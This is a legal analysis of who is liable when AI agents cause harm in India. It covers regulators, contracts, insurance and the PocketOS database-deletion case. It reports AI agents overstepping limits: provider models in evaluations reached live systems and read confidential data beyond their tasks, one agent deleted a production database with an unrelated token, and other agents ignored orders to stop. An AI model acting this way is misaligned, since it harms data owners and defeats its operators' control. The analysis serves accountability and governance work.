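The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is the national cyber security agency. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes its directions under the Information Technology Act as binding. The main ones, issued in April 2022, require companies to report listed incidents within six hours of noticing them or being told of them. The list includes unauthorised access, data breaches, and attacks or suspicious activity that affect AI systems. CERT-In's FAQs limit this deadline to more serious incidents, including data breaches. Companies must also keep system logs for 180 days. Failure to comply can lead to up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 10 million rupees, or both.

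The list covers attacks on an agent more clearly than mistakes by one. An impostor who hides an instruction in a receipt has attacked an AI system. If an agent with valid access deletes the wrong records because it misunderstood a request, it's doubtful that anything on the list applies. The data protection Act is clearer about mistakes, since its definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure, alteration and loss of access. From May 2027, a company must tell the Board and the affected people about a breach without delay, and give the Board a fuller report within 72 hours. A mistake that exposes customer data could therefore require reports to two authorities on different deadlines.

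#### The October 2026 advisory on AI agents

On 15 October 2026 CERT-In published a critical-rated advisory on its *Advisories* page about agents as attackers. In one of the two kinds of incident it covers, criminals used freely available agent tools to break into Indian organisations for money. The tools cut the time between entry and final damage from days to a few hours, so an attack could be over before the six-hour reporting deadline. Reporting by then does little for the victim, though it may help CERT-In warn others. Victims that fixed only some of their weaknesses suffered larger attacks within days.

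The other kind came from model providers' own research and evaluation, not from criminals. Several providers told CERT-In that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during this work. The models went beyond what their assigned tasks authorised and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. Some agents found and used the same exposed credential in separate operations. None of the affected organisations noticed the access, and they learned of it only because the providers reviewed their tests and disclosed it.

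CERT-In found conventional weaknesses behind all the recent agent incidents it had observed, including keys left in source code, configuration files and the history of public code repositories, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026). This matters for liability because a company can't easily call an attack unforeseeable when the attacker used a key left in public code. Preventing such weaknesses is ordinary security work that a court or the Board could reasonably expect of any company that holds personal data.

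If the same thing happened after May 2027, a victim organisation that had left its credentials exposed could face the Act's largest penalty. It would also have to report to CERT-In within hours of the provider's call. CERT-In describes the providers' own disclosures as voluntary, so the whole process depended on companies choosing to report their own models.

The providers' duties under the data protection Act are less clear. A provider in this position isn't a processor, because the victim never engaged it. It might be a fiduciary, by the same reasoning as for the shop, because it set the purpose of the test and let its agent choose where to go. But the Act covers processing abroad only if it relates to offering goods or services to people in India, and a safety test doesn't. For the Act to apply, the Board would therefore have to accept that reading a server in India counts as processing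 in India.

The Information Technology Act may give the victims a better claim. Section 43 makes a person who accesses a computer without the owner's permission liable to pay compensation, even if the person wasn't dishonest. Section 75 extends the Act to conduct abroad that involves a computer in India. If a provider started the agent and connected it to the internet, its argument that the software gained access and the company did not seems weak. A victim's own carelessness might reduce its compensation.

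#### How much weight does CERT-In's guidance carry?

The advisory followed a longer document, CERT-In's (2026) Blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks, issued on 25 May. A separate section on the AI that organisations adopt recommends that they keep inventories of their AI systems and integrations, and restrict uploads of sensitive information to public AI services, according to JSA (2026). CERT-In also advises organisations to assess vendors, put controls in contracts and obtain an AI bill of materials, a list of a system's components, according to a summary on Mondaq. An inventory would address DSCI's warning about agents that a company never identified, and a bill of materials would help the shop learn whose model its vendor uses.

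Unlike the 2022 directions, recommendations like these don't bind companies. But the data protection Act requires "reasonable" safeguards without listing them all, and the Board will need some standard to judge them by. A company that ignored CERT-In's advice and then suffered the kind of attack it described would struggle to call its safeguards reasonable. A law firm argues in a note on Mondaq that the distinction between guidance and obligation is narrowing, particularly where risks could spread through a whole system. CERT-In's guidance is likely to carry more weight here than DSCI's, because CERT-In got its role from Parliament and has no members to protect.

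### What do the Reserve Bank and SEBI require?

Banks and securities firms face further rules on technology they buy from vendors. The table separates the binding rules of the Reserve Bank of India and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) from proposals and recommendations.

| Regulator | Document | Status | Position on AI bought from a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve Bank | Directions on outsourced IT services, 2023 | Binding | The bank remains responsible for work it outsources |
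| Reserve Bank | Report of its committee on AI in finance, August 2025 | Recommendations | The bank should remain liable for customers' losses |
| Reserve Bank | Guidance on model risk, June 2026 | Published as a draft | DSCI found gaps in the accountability of outside vendors |
| SEBI | Amended regulations for market intermediaries, February 2025 | Binding | The firm is "solely responsible" for the output it relies on |
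| SEBI | Consultation paper on responsible use of AI, June 2025 | Published as a proposal | Firms would test AI before use and tell clients when it directly affects them |

The Reserve Bank's outsourcing directions would cover an integrator that runs a loan agent for a bank. But as issued in 2023, they exclude off-the-shelf products that a bank licenses with little or no customisation. An assistant inside office software might fall under this exclusion when the bank buys it. It is less clear whether the exclusion would still apply if the vendor later added an agent that can edit customer records, because the risk would be much greater even though the bank had still customised nothing.

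The Reserve Bank's committee on AI recommended that banks remain liable to customers for losses, but that supervisors be lenient about a first failure if the bank had sound safeguards such as audits and incident reporting. A bank whose AI agent sent a customer's money to the wrong account would have to refund the customer, but might escape a penalty. This would encourage banks to report failures without leaving customers to bear the losses. The committee would withdraw the leniency for repeated breaches or gross negligence.

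SEBI's wording is the strictest. A broker that uses an AI tool is solely responsible for investors' data, the tool's output and compliance with the law. This applies whether the broker built or bought the tool, and whatever the scale of its use. If a vendor's agent gives 500 investors false information about a fund, the broker can't avoid responsibility by blaming the vendor's model.

Both regulators are still expanding their work on AI. Khaitan & Co (2026) report that the finance minister met bank leaders, the Reserve Bank and CERT-In in April 2026 to assess cyber risks from AI, and that SEBI set up a task force on AI-related threats. A bank that now drafts a contract for an AI agent should therefore expect to revise it.

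### What would TRAI require of telecom operators?

The Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) released draft AI guidelines on 30 October 2026, the same day as DSCI's guide. The draft would hold operators such as Airtel and Jio "directly answerable" for anything that goes wrong with AI in their networks and services, including vendors' AI, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026).

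TRAI presents the draft as a way to apply the national AI governance guidelines consistently in telecoms, according to Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026). Its chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, had outlined much of the approach at an industry event six weeks earlier. He said that operators should keep logs of AI decisions and test models before use, and that automation should not obscure accountability, as The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reported. He also asked whether operators could quickly override a wrong decision and keep a service running if its AI failed.

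EconoTimes' *India's TRAI Proposes AI Rules for Applicable Authorized Telecom Entities* (2026) gives the fullest account of the draft. The draft covers licensed service providers and companies authorised to build, operate, maintain or expand networks, if they use AI or plan to. Each would need a board-approved AI policy and would have to review it at least once every financial year. A committee under a senior executive would oversee AI governance and safety. A designated officer would have to approve each AI system before use, and the company would have to assess the system's validity, conformity and impact before deploying or changing it.

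That last duty could be difficult to meet with purchased AI, because the model provider can change it without notice. The operator would need a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees notice of updates.

Operators would classify each system as high, medium or low risk. Kumar, in *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (2026), says a system that manages network traffic could be high-risk because a wrong decision could cut off mobile service in an area. A chatbot that answers routine questions may be in a lower category. That seems reasonable for a chatbot that explains tariffs, but an agent that can issue replacement SIM cards could give an impostor control of a customer's phone number and the one-time passwords her bank texts to it. Both might be called customer-service chatbots, so TRAI would do well to make operators classify them by what they can do.

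Operators would have to record and investigate AI incidents. The draft has four levels of severity, from critical to low, and operators would report incidents in the top two to TRAI. But TRAI has not defined the levels or set deadlines for the reports, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. Until it does, an operator can't know whether it must report a single fraudulent SIM replacement, or how soon. Operators would also keep one database of AI incidents and another of users' complaints of harm, including how each complaint was resolved. The second database could help a customer show that hers was not the first such complaint, if she can obtain it.

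TRAI invited comments until 27 November on the draft, which is not yet binding. EconoTimes reports that the draft includes no estimate of compliance costs and no date for a final decision.

### Do the TRAI draft and the DSCI guide conflict?

DSCI argues that liability isn't a choice between the company that uses an agent and one company upstream, but TRAI's draft rules would make the company that uses the agent answerable for everything. Suppose a telecom operator's agent gives an impostor a replacement SIM because a vendor's identity check accepted a forged document, and the impostor then takes 200,000 rupees from the customer's bank account. Under the draft, the operator would have to investigate the incident and could not refer TRAI to the vendor instead.

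As reported, the draft would not stop an operator that compensates a customer from seeking to recover the money from the vendor. TRAI's rule would determine who answers to the regulator, and DSCI's argument would still apply to how the companies divide the loss, so on this reading the two hardly conflict. The reported provisions also don't give the customer a right to compensation, so she would still need a claim in contract, negligence or consumer law.

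Some of DSCI's language reads as an objection to any rule that holds one company responsible. If that is its position, the conflict is greater. DSCI calls an either/or choice legally flawed, but the data protection Act and SEBI's rule for brokers already take much this approach. DSCI's prediction of commercial paralysis can also be tested, because SEBI's rule has bound brokers since February 2025. If such rules stop companies from adopting AI, brokers should have fallen behind comparable firms in adopting it.

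DSCI has a stronger case where money can't solve the problem. TRAI may want an operator to correct a model that blocks legitimate customers as fraudsters, but only the model provider can retrain it. The operator could put a filter around the model or switch it off, perhaps losing its fraud detection. A right to recover money from the provider later doesn't help the operator obey the regulator now. The draft's duties reportedly apply only to operators and other authorised companies, so if one of three operators using the same faulty model found the fault, the provider would have no duty under the draft to warn the other two.

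A small internet service provider lacks Reliance Jio's bargaining power with vendors, but it would be just as answerable for the vendors' AI. A rule about who answers to the regulator could therefore, in practice, leave the small provider bearing the whole loss.

TRAI could deal with much of this by specifying what operators must obtain from their vendors. The Reserve Bank's outsourcing directions already require banks to secure the right to audit their service providers, and access for the Reserve Bank itself. A similar rule for telecom AI would keep operators answerable to TRAI and give them the records they need to investigate failures and prove claims against vendors. It would also help small operators, because vendors would have to accept the same minimum terms to sell to any operator in India.

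## How do contracts and insurance divide the loss?

Most companies that use AI agents have no regulator telling them what to demand from vendors, so they have to negotiate their own terms. Legal60 expects that an agent's developer and the company using it will divide liability mainly according to their contract.

That contract can't take away the claim of someone who never agreed to it. In an example from the Contract Act, as published by India Code, A owes B 1,000 rupees, and B owes C the same sum. B tells A to credit C instead, but C doesn't agree, so B still owes C the money. The online shop is in B's position if its contract makes the integrator responsible for the agent's mistakes, because the customer can still claim from the shop. Section 132 applies the same idea to two people who jointly promise something to a third. They may agree privately that one will pay only if the other defaults,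 but this doesn't affect the third person's rights, even if he knew about their agreement.

### What can a company recover if the contract is silent?

By default, Section 73 requires a party that breaks a contract to pay for losses that arose naturally from the breach, or that both sides knew were likely when they made the contract. The party doesn't have to pay for remote or indirect losses.

The shop therefore has to show a broken promise, which is difficult when an agent simply makes a poor decision. In an example from Legal60, an agent reviews a company's advertising, concludes that no campaign is effective and cancels them all. The company loses users, but the agent arguably acted within its discretion. The company may have no claim unless the developer promised something about how the agent would use that discretion.

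The integrator's liability also depends on what it knew. In one of the Act's illustrations, a builder knows that his client has agreed to let the new house to a tenant. The house collapses, and the builder must cover the compensation that the client pays the tenant. In another, a manufacturer fails to deliver a machine on time but doesn't have to cover what the buyer pays a third party, because nobody had told him about the buyer's contract with that party. Suppose the shop has promised a hotel chain 200 heaters by 1 December, and the integrator's faulty work lets an agent cancel the shipment. The shop's chance of recovering what it pays the hotels depends largely on whether the integrator knew about the order when it signed. The shop could easily inform the integrator by listing in their contract the main commitments that depend on the agent.

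The parties can also agree in advance what a breach will cost. The integrator might promise 100,000 rupees for every hour that an agent keeps running after the shop orders it to stop. Under Section 74, the court awards reasonable compensation up to the agreed sum. The section doesn't require proof of actual loss, but Alaya Legal notes that courts generally still expect the claimant to show a legal injury, with some flexibility when a loss is hard to measure. If the agent runs for five extra hours and does 2 million rupees of damage, the shop can recover at most 500,000 rupees for that breach. The shop therefore has reason not to accept a low figure just to get the contract signed.

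### What do vendors' standard terms change?

A warranty is a promise about the product. The law firm Clifford Chance, whose account is not specific to India, says suppliers typically provide online software "as is", without such promises, unless a customer negotiates hard. Many AI contracts add that customers should not rely on the output. An agent's output includes its actions, so the vendor of an agent that issues refunds can disclaim responsibility for those refunds.

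A vendor can't honestly promise that an agent will never make a mistake, but it can promise that a check outside the model will block any order above 500,000 rupees. If the purchasing agent then orders 5 million rupees' worth of packing boxes, the order probably binds the shop, but the vendor has broken a specific promise. Under section 73, the shop's damages depend partly on how it could have reduced its loss. If it could resell 4.5 million rupees' worth of surplus boxes for 3 million, it could expect to recover about 1.5 million from the vendor.

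Standard terms also tend to exclude lost profits, lost data and "consequential" or "indirect" loss. Clifford Chance points out that a defective agent is likely to cause these losses, for example by mispricing a product or deleting a database. Indian statutes don't define consequential loss, as CMS explains, so courts interpret it through section 73. The shop and its vendor could spend months arguing over whether a wrong refund is a direct loss. A safer contract would name the losses the vendor will cover, such as wrong payments and the cost of restoring data.

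Indian courts ordinarily enforce liability caps, which suppliers often set at the fees a customer has paid. Bar and Bench's *Commercial law monologues* cites a Supreme Court case about the courier DHL and distinguishes a cap from a clause that excludes all liability. In *Simplex Concrete Piles (India) Limited v. Union of India*, the Delhi High Court held that a clause barring all section 73 damages is void. According to KNA LLP's *Section 73's Shadow*, that principle does not prevent companies from capping liability or excluding indirect losses.

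A vendor that charges for an agent but accepts no liability takes a legal risk that it could avoid by accepting liability up to a small cap. It is less clear how a court would treat a cap so small that it amounts to accepting no liability, such as 2,000 rupees against a loss of 5 million. Section 28 clearly voids any clause that shortens the time a party has to enforce its contractual rights, so a vendor could not rely on a rule that customers must sue within 60 days. Such a rule would be especially harsh because an agent's mistakes can go unnoticed for months. But these rules may not help if a foreign vendor's terms choose another country's law.

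#### When does an indemnity help?

An indemnity can cover a loss even if the supplier broke no other promise. Clifford Chance reports that standard indemnities, where suppliers offer them, are narrow and mostly cover intellectual property claims. A shop might be covered if a photographer sues over an image the shop's agent generated, but not if a neighbour sues over a fire the agent caused.

Section 124 defines an indemnity as a promise to save someone from loss caused by the promisor's conduct or that of "any other person". Software isn't a person, so an integrator might argue that a promise to cover the agent's own acts falls outside the definition. The argument is weak if a third party has sued, because the section's illustration covers the consequences of such proceedings. A court could probably enforce the promise as an ordinary contract anyway. The shop can avoid the dispute by having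 the integrator promise to cover any loss arising from the agent's actions, whether or not the integrator was at fault.

Section 125 lets the holder of an indemnity recover damages it had to pay in a lawsuit, along with reasonable legal costs and the cost of a sensible settlement. It can recover costs or a settlement only if it didn't go against the indemnifier's orders. All of this depends on there being a lawsuit, so if the agent misleads 300 customers and the shop promptly refunds them, the integrator could argue that section 125 doesn't cover voluntary refunds. The contract should cover them expressly, since otherwise the shop has a reason to make its customers sue.

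An indemnity for regulatory penalties is less likely to be enforceable. Section 23 makes an agreement void if it would defeat the provisions of a law, and a supplier might argue that a penalty loses its purpose when somebody else pays it. The shop would have a stronger claim for the cost of investigating the breach and telling the people affected.

#### Which terms help to control the agent?

Older software contracts seldom give customers the rights they need to supervise an agent. Clifford Chance warns that companies may be unable to see an agent's logs, override it in real time or get the supplier's help with an investigation. Terms that grant these rights can prevent a loss, or at least give the customer the evidence to recover it.

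| Term | What the user organisation could ask for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | A list of the accounts, actions and amounts the agent may handle, and a duty on the supplier to enforce the limits in software | An action outside the list is evidence of a breach |
| Access to logs | Copies of inputs, actions and model versions, kept for an agreed period | The company can prove which part failed |
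| Notice of model changes | 30 days' notice, a chance to test, and the right to stay on the old version for a time | An update can change behaviour that the company has already approved |
| Right to suspend | A control the company can use itself, and a supplier on call to help | Waiting for a support desk could multiply the loss |

The right to suspend the agent can also work against the shop. If the shop could have stopped the agent at 9 a.m. but waited until noon, the supplier will argue that the shop should bear the losses from those three hours. Before asking for this right, the shop needs to assign somebody to watch the agent.

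### Who pays for a loss of 10 crore rupees?

In this invented example, a retail chain's AI agent disables the temperature limit on thousands of heaters. The resulting fires and a recall cost the chain 100 million rupees (10 crore), including compensation to customers and their neighbours. The contract makes the integrator responsible for the whole loss but caps its liability at 20 million rupees (2 crore). The model provider must reimburse the integrator for faults in the model, up to 2 million rupees (20 lakh).

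The chain recovers 2 crore from the integrator and bears the other 8 crore. The integrator recovers 0.2 crore from the model provider, so it bears 1.8 crore. The table shows how other arrangements would change the result. The figures are in crore rupees and assume that the integrator has no other creditors.

| Arrangement | Retail chain | Integrator | Model provider | Integrator's insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
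| Both caps apply | 8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The integrator has no cap and can pay | 0 | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The integrator has no cap, but only 2.8 crore of its own | 7 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| The same integrator has insurance that pays 5 crore | 2 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 5 |
| The integrator has closed, and nobody recovers anything from it or the provider | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the integrator's cap shifts 8 crore of the loss from the chain to the integrator, and none to the model provider. An integrator that might earn 50 lakh from the project would be foolish to accept this unless it could raise its price, buy insurance or get a higher cap from the provider. If it accepts anyway, its promise may be worth much less to the chain than it appears. An unlimited promise from an integrator that has only 2.8 crore saves the chain just 1 crore compared with the original cap. The chain might do better with a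 cap of 5 crore and proof of insurance for that amount.

These results also assume that everyone harmed by the fires claims from the chain. If neighbours with 3 crore of damage proved negligence against the model provider, they could collect the full amount from it, because they never agreed to its 20-lakh cap. The cap limits only what the provider owes the integrator, so the provider's total losses could exceed it.

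### Do insurers cover an agent's mistakes?

Indian companies can't assume that their insurance covers losses from AI agents that act unexpectedly or without authorisation. Existing policies may not clearly cover such losses, according to Business Standard's *AI poses new risks, makes assessment more complex* (2026), which reported from an industry summit in October. Insurance executives there also discussed the difficulty of pricing cyber incidents that spread through shared technology and produce many claims at once.

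The difficulty arises partly because companies buy several policies with gaps between them. The lawyer Shukla explains in *India's fintech boom needs a new conversation on liability insurance* that general liability insurance covers injury and property damage, while cyber insurance covers events such as break-ins, data breaches and ransomware. The heater fires resemble a general liability claim, and a stolen customer database resembles a cyber claim. If an agent orders too many packing boxes, nobody has been injured and no intruder was involved, so the loss might fall under neither policy.

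Professional indemnity insurance covers claims that a company's services caused a client loss, so it might pay if the integrator made the mistake. Shukla warns technology companies that years without a claim don't prove they have enough cover. Insurance also may not cover everything a company agrees to in a generous contract, because many liability policies exclude obligations that exist only because the company promised them. An integrator should therefore show its insurer the indemnity before signing it.

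Insurers abroad are responding to AI differently depending on the type of policy. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI, not excluding it. QBE, for example, still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Coverage is less clear when there is no attacker and no misuse of credentials. If an agent works as designed but makes an expensive decision, some insurers may treat the loss as a non-cyber event. Executives have also discussed excluding failures of a single model that harm many companies at once.

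General liability insurers in the United States have gone further. Three standard endorsements exclude various harms arising from generative AI, and a lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use them. The broadest excludes bodily injury and property damage, so an insurer could use it to refuse a claim for the heater fires if a language model issued the command. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies. This evidence is American, and Indian policies may be worded differently. But an Indian exporter that buys a global policy, or a subsidiary under an American parent's policy, could have one of these exclusions without knowing it.

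Marsh, a large insurance broker, opposes broad AI exclusions. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes its chief executive, John Doyle, as saying they could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers have an interest in keeping cover available because they earn money by arranging it, but Doyle's point is reasonable given that ordinary office software contains AI. Policies that don't mention AI aren't much better for policyholders. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that they could lead to disputes over cyber, professional and third-party claims.

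Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell cover for specific AI risks, including models that underperform or produce false output. It is unclear how easily a small Indian retailer could buy this cover, or at what price, since insurers have little claims history. A company renewing any policy can at least describe its agent to the insurer and ask for a written answer on whether the policy covers a wrong payment, a deleted database and physical damage.

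### Can small firms negotiate any of this?

Large customers have the best chance of negotiating better liability terms. Clifford Chance thinks customers may be able to get higher caps, wider indemnities and audit rights for expensive or custom-built agents, but perhaps not for off-the-shelf tools. Shukla says enterprise customers in India already expect technology vendors to indemnify them for failures. Dhruvaraj (September 2026) reported in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* that enterprises were revisiting contracts before renewal because AI had reduced the time and staff needed for the work. A client that is already renegotiating the price is in a good position to ask for better liability terms too, though that was not these enterprises' aim.

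A small shop paying 50,000 rupees a year has little to offer in return. Indian law gives it some protection, because the Supreme Court established in 1986 that courts will not enforce unfair terms between parties with unequal bargaining power, according to Conventus Law (2020). But this may not help a shop that buys an agent for its business, because even a small shop is then a business making a commercial deal. The Asian Business Law Institute's *"Do you know" series* (2024) says courts are most likely to uphold a limit on liability in a commercial deal between businesses, or when the parties have similar bargaining power.

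Small integrators may be in an even worse position. A ten-person firm that builds an agent for a bank may have to accept both the bank's demand for a full indemnity and the model provider's fee-based cap on liability. It would then bear most of the risk despite having the least money.

The shop has more control over what the agent can do than over the vendor's terms. For example, the shop can limit the purchasing agent's total spending without anyone's consent, and that would probably protect the shop much better than raising the vendor's liability cap from 50,000 rupees to 100,000.

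Large companies are also limiting their agents. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports a survey of 500 enterprises worldwide by Infosys and HfS Research. Only 12 per cent were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data, and almost 60 per cent used their most advanced agents for simple, rules-based tasks. A restricted agent saves less labour, but a small firm can absorb that more easily than a lawsuit.

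Small firms could also get better terms if they didn't have to negotiate individually. A vendor is unlikely to raise its liability cap for one small customer, but it could offer log downloads, notice of model changes and a stop button to every customer at little extra cost. DSCI, whose members include both integrators and their customers, is well placed to draft standard clauses for these, though model providers would be harder to persuade.

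## How would responsibility fall in a real failure?

The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 is a good test of DSCI's approach because it involved several suppliers and two of the companies published detailed accounts. Car rental firms use PocketOS's software to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Anysphere makes Cursor, the coding agent involved, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, stored the database.

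### Nine seconds, then two days

The fullest account is by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes shouldn't reach customers. It ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. To do this, it used an API token, a kind of digital key, from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete volumes. Nine seconds after the agent sent a single command, the live database was gone, apparently along with the backups in the same volume.

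Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, drivers came to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers reconstruct recent bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

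Railway then recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Cooper told Leib that his team had restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. Any claim would therefore be mainly for about two days of disruption and the cost of repairs, not for lost data.

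### What do the companies admit and dispute?

Railway accepted some of the blame. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deletions through the API took effect at once, although Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo them. Railway has since added the delay to the API. He also conceded that it wasn't obvious which level of access to choose when creating a token. Cooper was less contrite and blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the model's role for a later post. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anysphere or Anthropic about their roles.

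Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, and PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. If he is right, PocketOS could have avoided the loss by choosing a narrower one, though the option does little to protect customers who can't see it.

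They also disagree about the backups. Crane believed the agent had deleted them, but Railway says they only looked unavailable and that it keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. Crane's belief was reasonable, because Railway's *Backups* documentation page warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups".

It is also unclear how a task in staging reached live data. The agent later said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. PocketOS may have undermined the separation itself by connecting both environments to one volume, or the agent may have picked the wrong volume, in which case PocketOS's set-up was sounder.

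### What could each company have done?

In DSCI's groups, PocketOS is the user organisation, Anthropic the model provider and Railway the cloud provider. Anysphere is a tool provider, though it could equally be a product company, since Cursor is a finished product. Nobody in the published accounts acted as an outside integrator.

| Company | What it did or failed to do | What would have prevented or reduced the loss |
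|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (user organisation) | Left a powerful token where the agent could read it; had no recent backup outside the volume | Keeping live credentials away from the agent; a daily copy stored elsewhere |
| Anysphere (tool provider) | Supplied an agent that could send a destructive command nobody had requested | A block outside the model on deletions that no person has approved |
| Anthropic (model provider) | Supplied a model that guessed what the command would affect | Training that makes the model stop and ask when a credential fails |
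| Railway (cloud provider) | Issued a token with more access than its purpose required; deleted the volume at once; took more than a day to find the backups | The 48-hour delay that its dashboard already had |

Better training is the least certain of these precautions to work, because it makes such behaviour rarer without ruling it out. Crane similarly argues that written instructions to a model are only advisory and that APIs and tokens should enforce the limits. He is right, but PocketOS also relied on written instructions.

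None of the companies could easily call the accident unforeseeable. Crane notes that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team had acknowledged a critical bug after an agent kept running commands despite an order to stop. A company that suffers a similar loss would have even less excuse now that Fadilpašić (2026) has reported, in *'I broke something'*, that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

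### What could PocketOS recover if it were Indian?

Suppose PocketOS were based in Pune and its customers were Indian car rental firms. A court with all the evidence might reach a different view from the analysis below.

#### Railway

Railway's best defence is that it did what its customer asked. The command carried PocketOS's own token and came from software working for PocketOS, so it would probably count as PocketOS's message under section 11 of the Information Technology Act. PocketOS's better argument is that Railway was careless to carry out such a command immediately. The delay on deletions made through the dashboard shows that Railway knew customers delete things by accident and had a practical remedy. This is stronger evidence than its later change to the API, because a company can improve a product after an accident without having been careless before it.

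Railway was also seeking this kind of customer. Crane points out that, the day before the deletion, it had promoted its service for connecting AI agents. Abdelwahab replies that the service gives agents short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, so "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is too confident, since this agent bypassed the service and called the API directly.

Even a good claim against Railway might be worth little. Its *Terms of Service* cap damages and require arbitration. Railway told a customer in a forum thread about a different outage, *Formal Request for Compensation Regarding the Recent Service Outage*, that its Pro plan had no contractual uptime guarantee or credits, but that the customer could request a refund on eligible invoices.

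#### Anysphere

According to Crane, Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that "can stop" commands that would destroy production environments. If these guardrails rarely worked, PocketOS could argue under the Contract Act that Anysphere had misrepresented its product. Anysphere would reply that "can stop" is weaker than "will stop", and that its terms are the entire agreement between the parties.

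Those terms strongly favour Anysphere. In September 2026, Anysphere's *Terms of Service* provided Cursor "as is" and capped liability at 100 dollars or the previous six months' fees, whichever was greater. They also made the customer bear all the risks of using the agent's suggestions. That last term was in place before the deletion. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, recorded it in an update of June 2025.

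Another clause makes customers solely responsible, including for data loss, if they let Cursor run code without manual confirmation. Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS had allowed this. If it had, Anysphere would rely heavily on the clause. If it hadn't, and Cursor ran the command anyway, the clause wouldn't apply and the claim would be much stronger.

PocketOS might also have to sue in Texas. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), Anysphere replaced arbitration in August with lawsuits under Texas law in the courts of two Texas counties. The new clause covers disputes regardless of when the conduct occurred, so it is meant to apply to a loss from April. PocketOS could object that it hadn't agreed to the clause before the loss, and the clause makes an exception where a customer's own national law forbids it. But if the clause were enforced, the Indian doctrines in DSCI's guide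 would largely not apply to this claim.

#### Anthropic

If PocketOS used Claude through its Cursor subscription, it probably had no contract with Anthropic for that use. It would then have to prove negligence, including that a model provider has a duty to protect its customers' customers from financial loss and that better training would probably have prevented this deletion.

If PocketOS had connected Cursor to its own Anthropic account, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* would apply. They leave the customer to judge where human review is appropriate, exclude liability for lost data and profits, and cap other liability at twelve months' fees. PocketOS could sue under that contract but could recover very little.

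### What could the rental firms and their customers claim?

The rental firms would claim first against PocketOS, because they paid it for a working booking system. PocketOS couldn't defend itself against that claim by blaming Cursor. The amount the firms could recover would depend on PocketOS's terms, which might cap its liability as tightly as its suppliers cap theirs. The firms couldn't use consumer law, because they bought the system as businesses.

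Suppose a driver had paid 9,000 rupees in advance, found no car waiting for her, and had to spend 14,000 on one elsewhere. Even without knowing about PocketOS, Railway or an AI agent, she could complain to a consumer commission that the rental firm's service was deficient, and ask for her 9,000 rupees back plus the extra 5,000.

The rental firms might also sue Railway or Anysphere in negligence, since they never accepted those companies' liability caps. Such a claim would be hard to win because most of their loss is financial and neither supplier had dealings with them. If a court still found several of the companies careless, the firms could collect the full damages from any one of them under composite negligence.

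Suppose the firms lose 1 million rupees (10 lakh) between them, and a court puts 50 per cent of the blame on Railway, 30 per cent on PocketOS and 20 per cent on Anysphere. The firms collect the whole sum from PocketOS, which should then recover all but its own 300,000 rupees from the other two. But if Railway's liability is capped at 100,000 rupees and Anysphere's at 60,000, PocketOS can recover only 160,000. It would bear the other 840,000, or 84 per cent of the loss, although it had only 30 per cent of the blame.

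If a rental firm sued Railway or Anysphere directly, PocketOS could still have to defend that supplier, depending on the details. Railway's terms oblige customers to defend it against certain claims by third parties, and Anysphere's do so where the customer misused the service or broke the terms.

If the same thing happened after May 2027, the rental firms would probably be the data fiduciaries for the drivers' data. They would then have to report the breach themselves, even though they had never heard of the agent.

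### Which records would decide the case?

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed and had "violated every principle" it was given. This apology is the best-known piece of evidence but one of the weakest, because it was a reply to an angry customer, not a record of what caused the command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that an AI system generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation, and that agents can be sycophantic.

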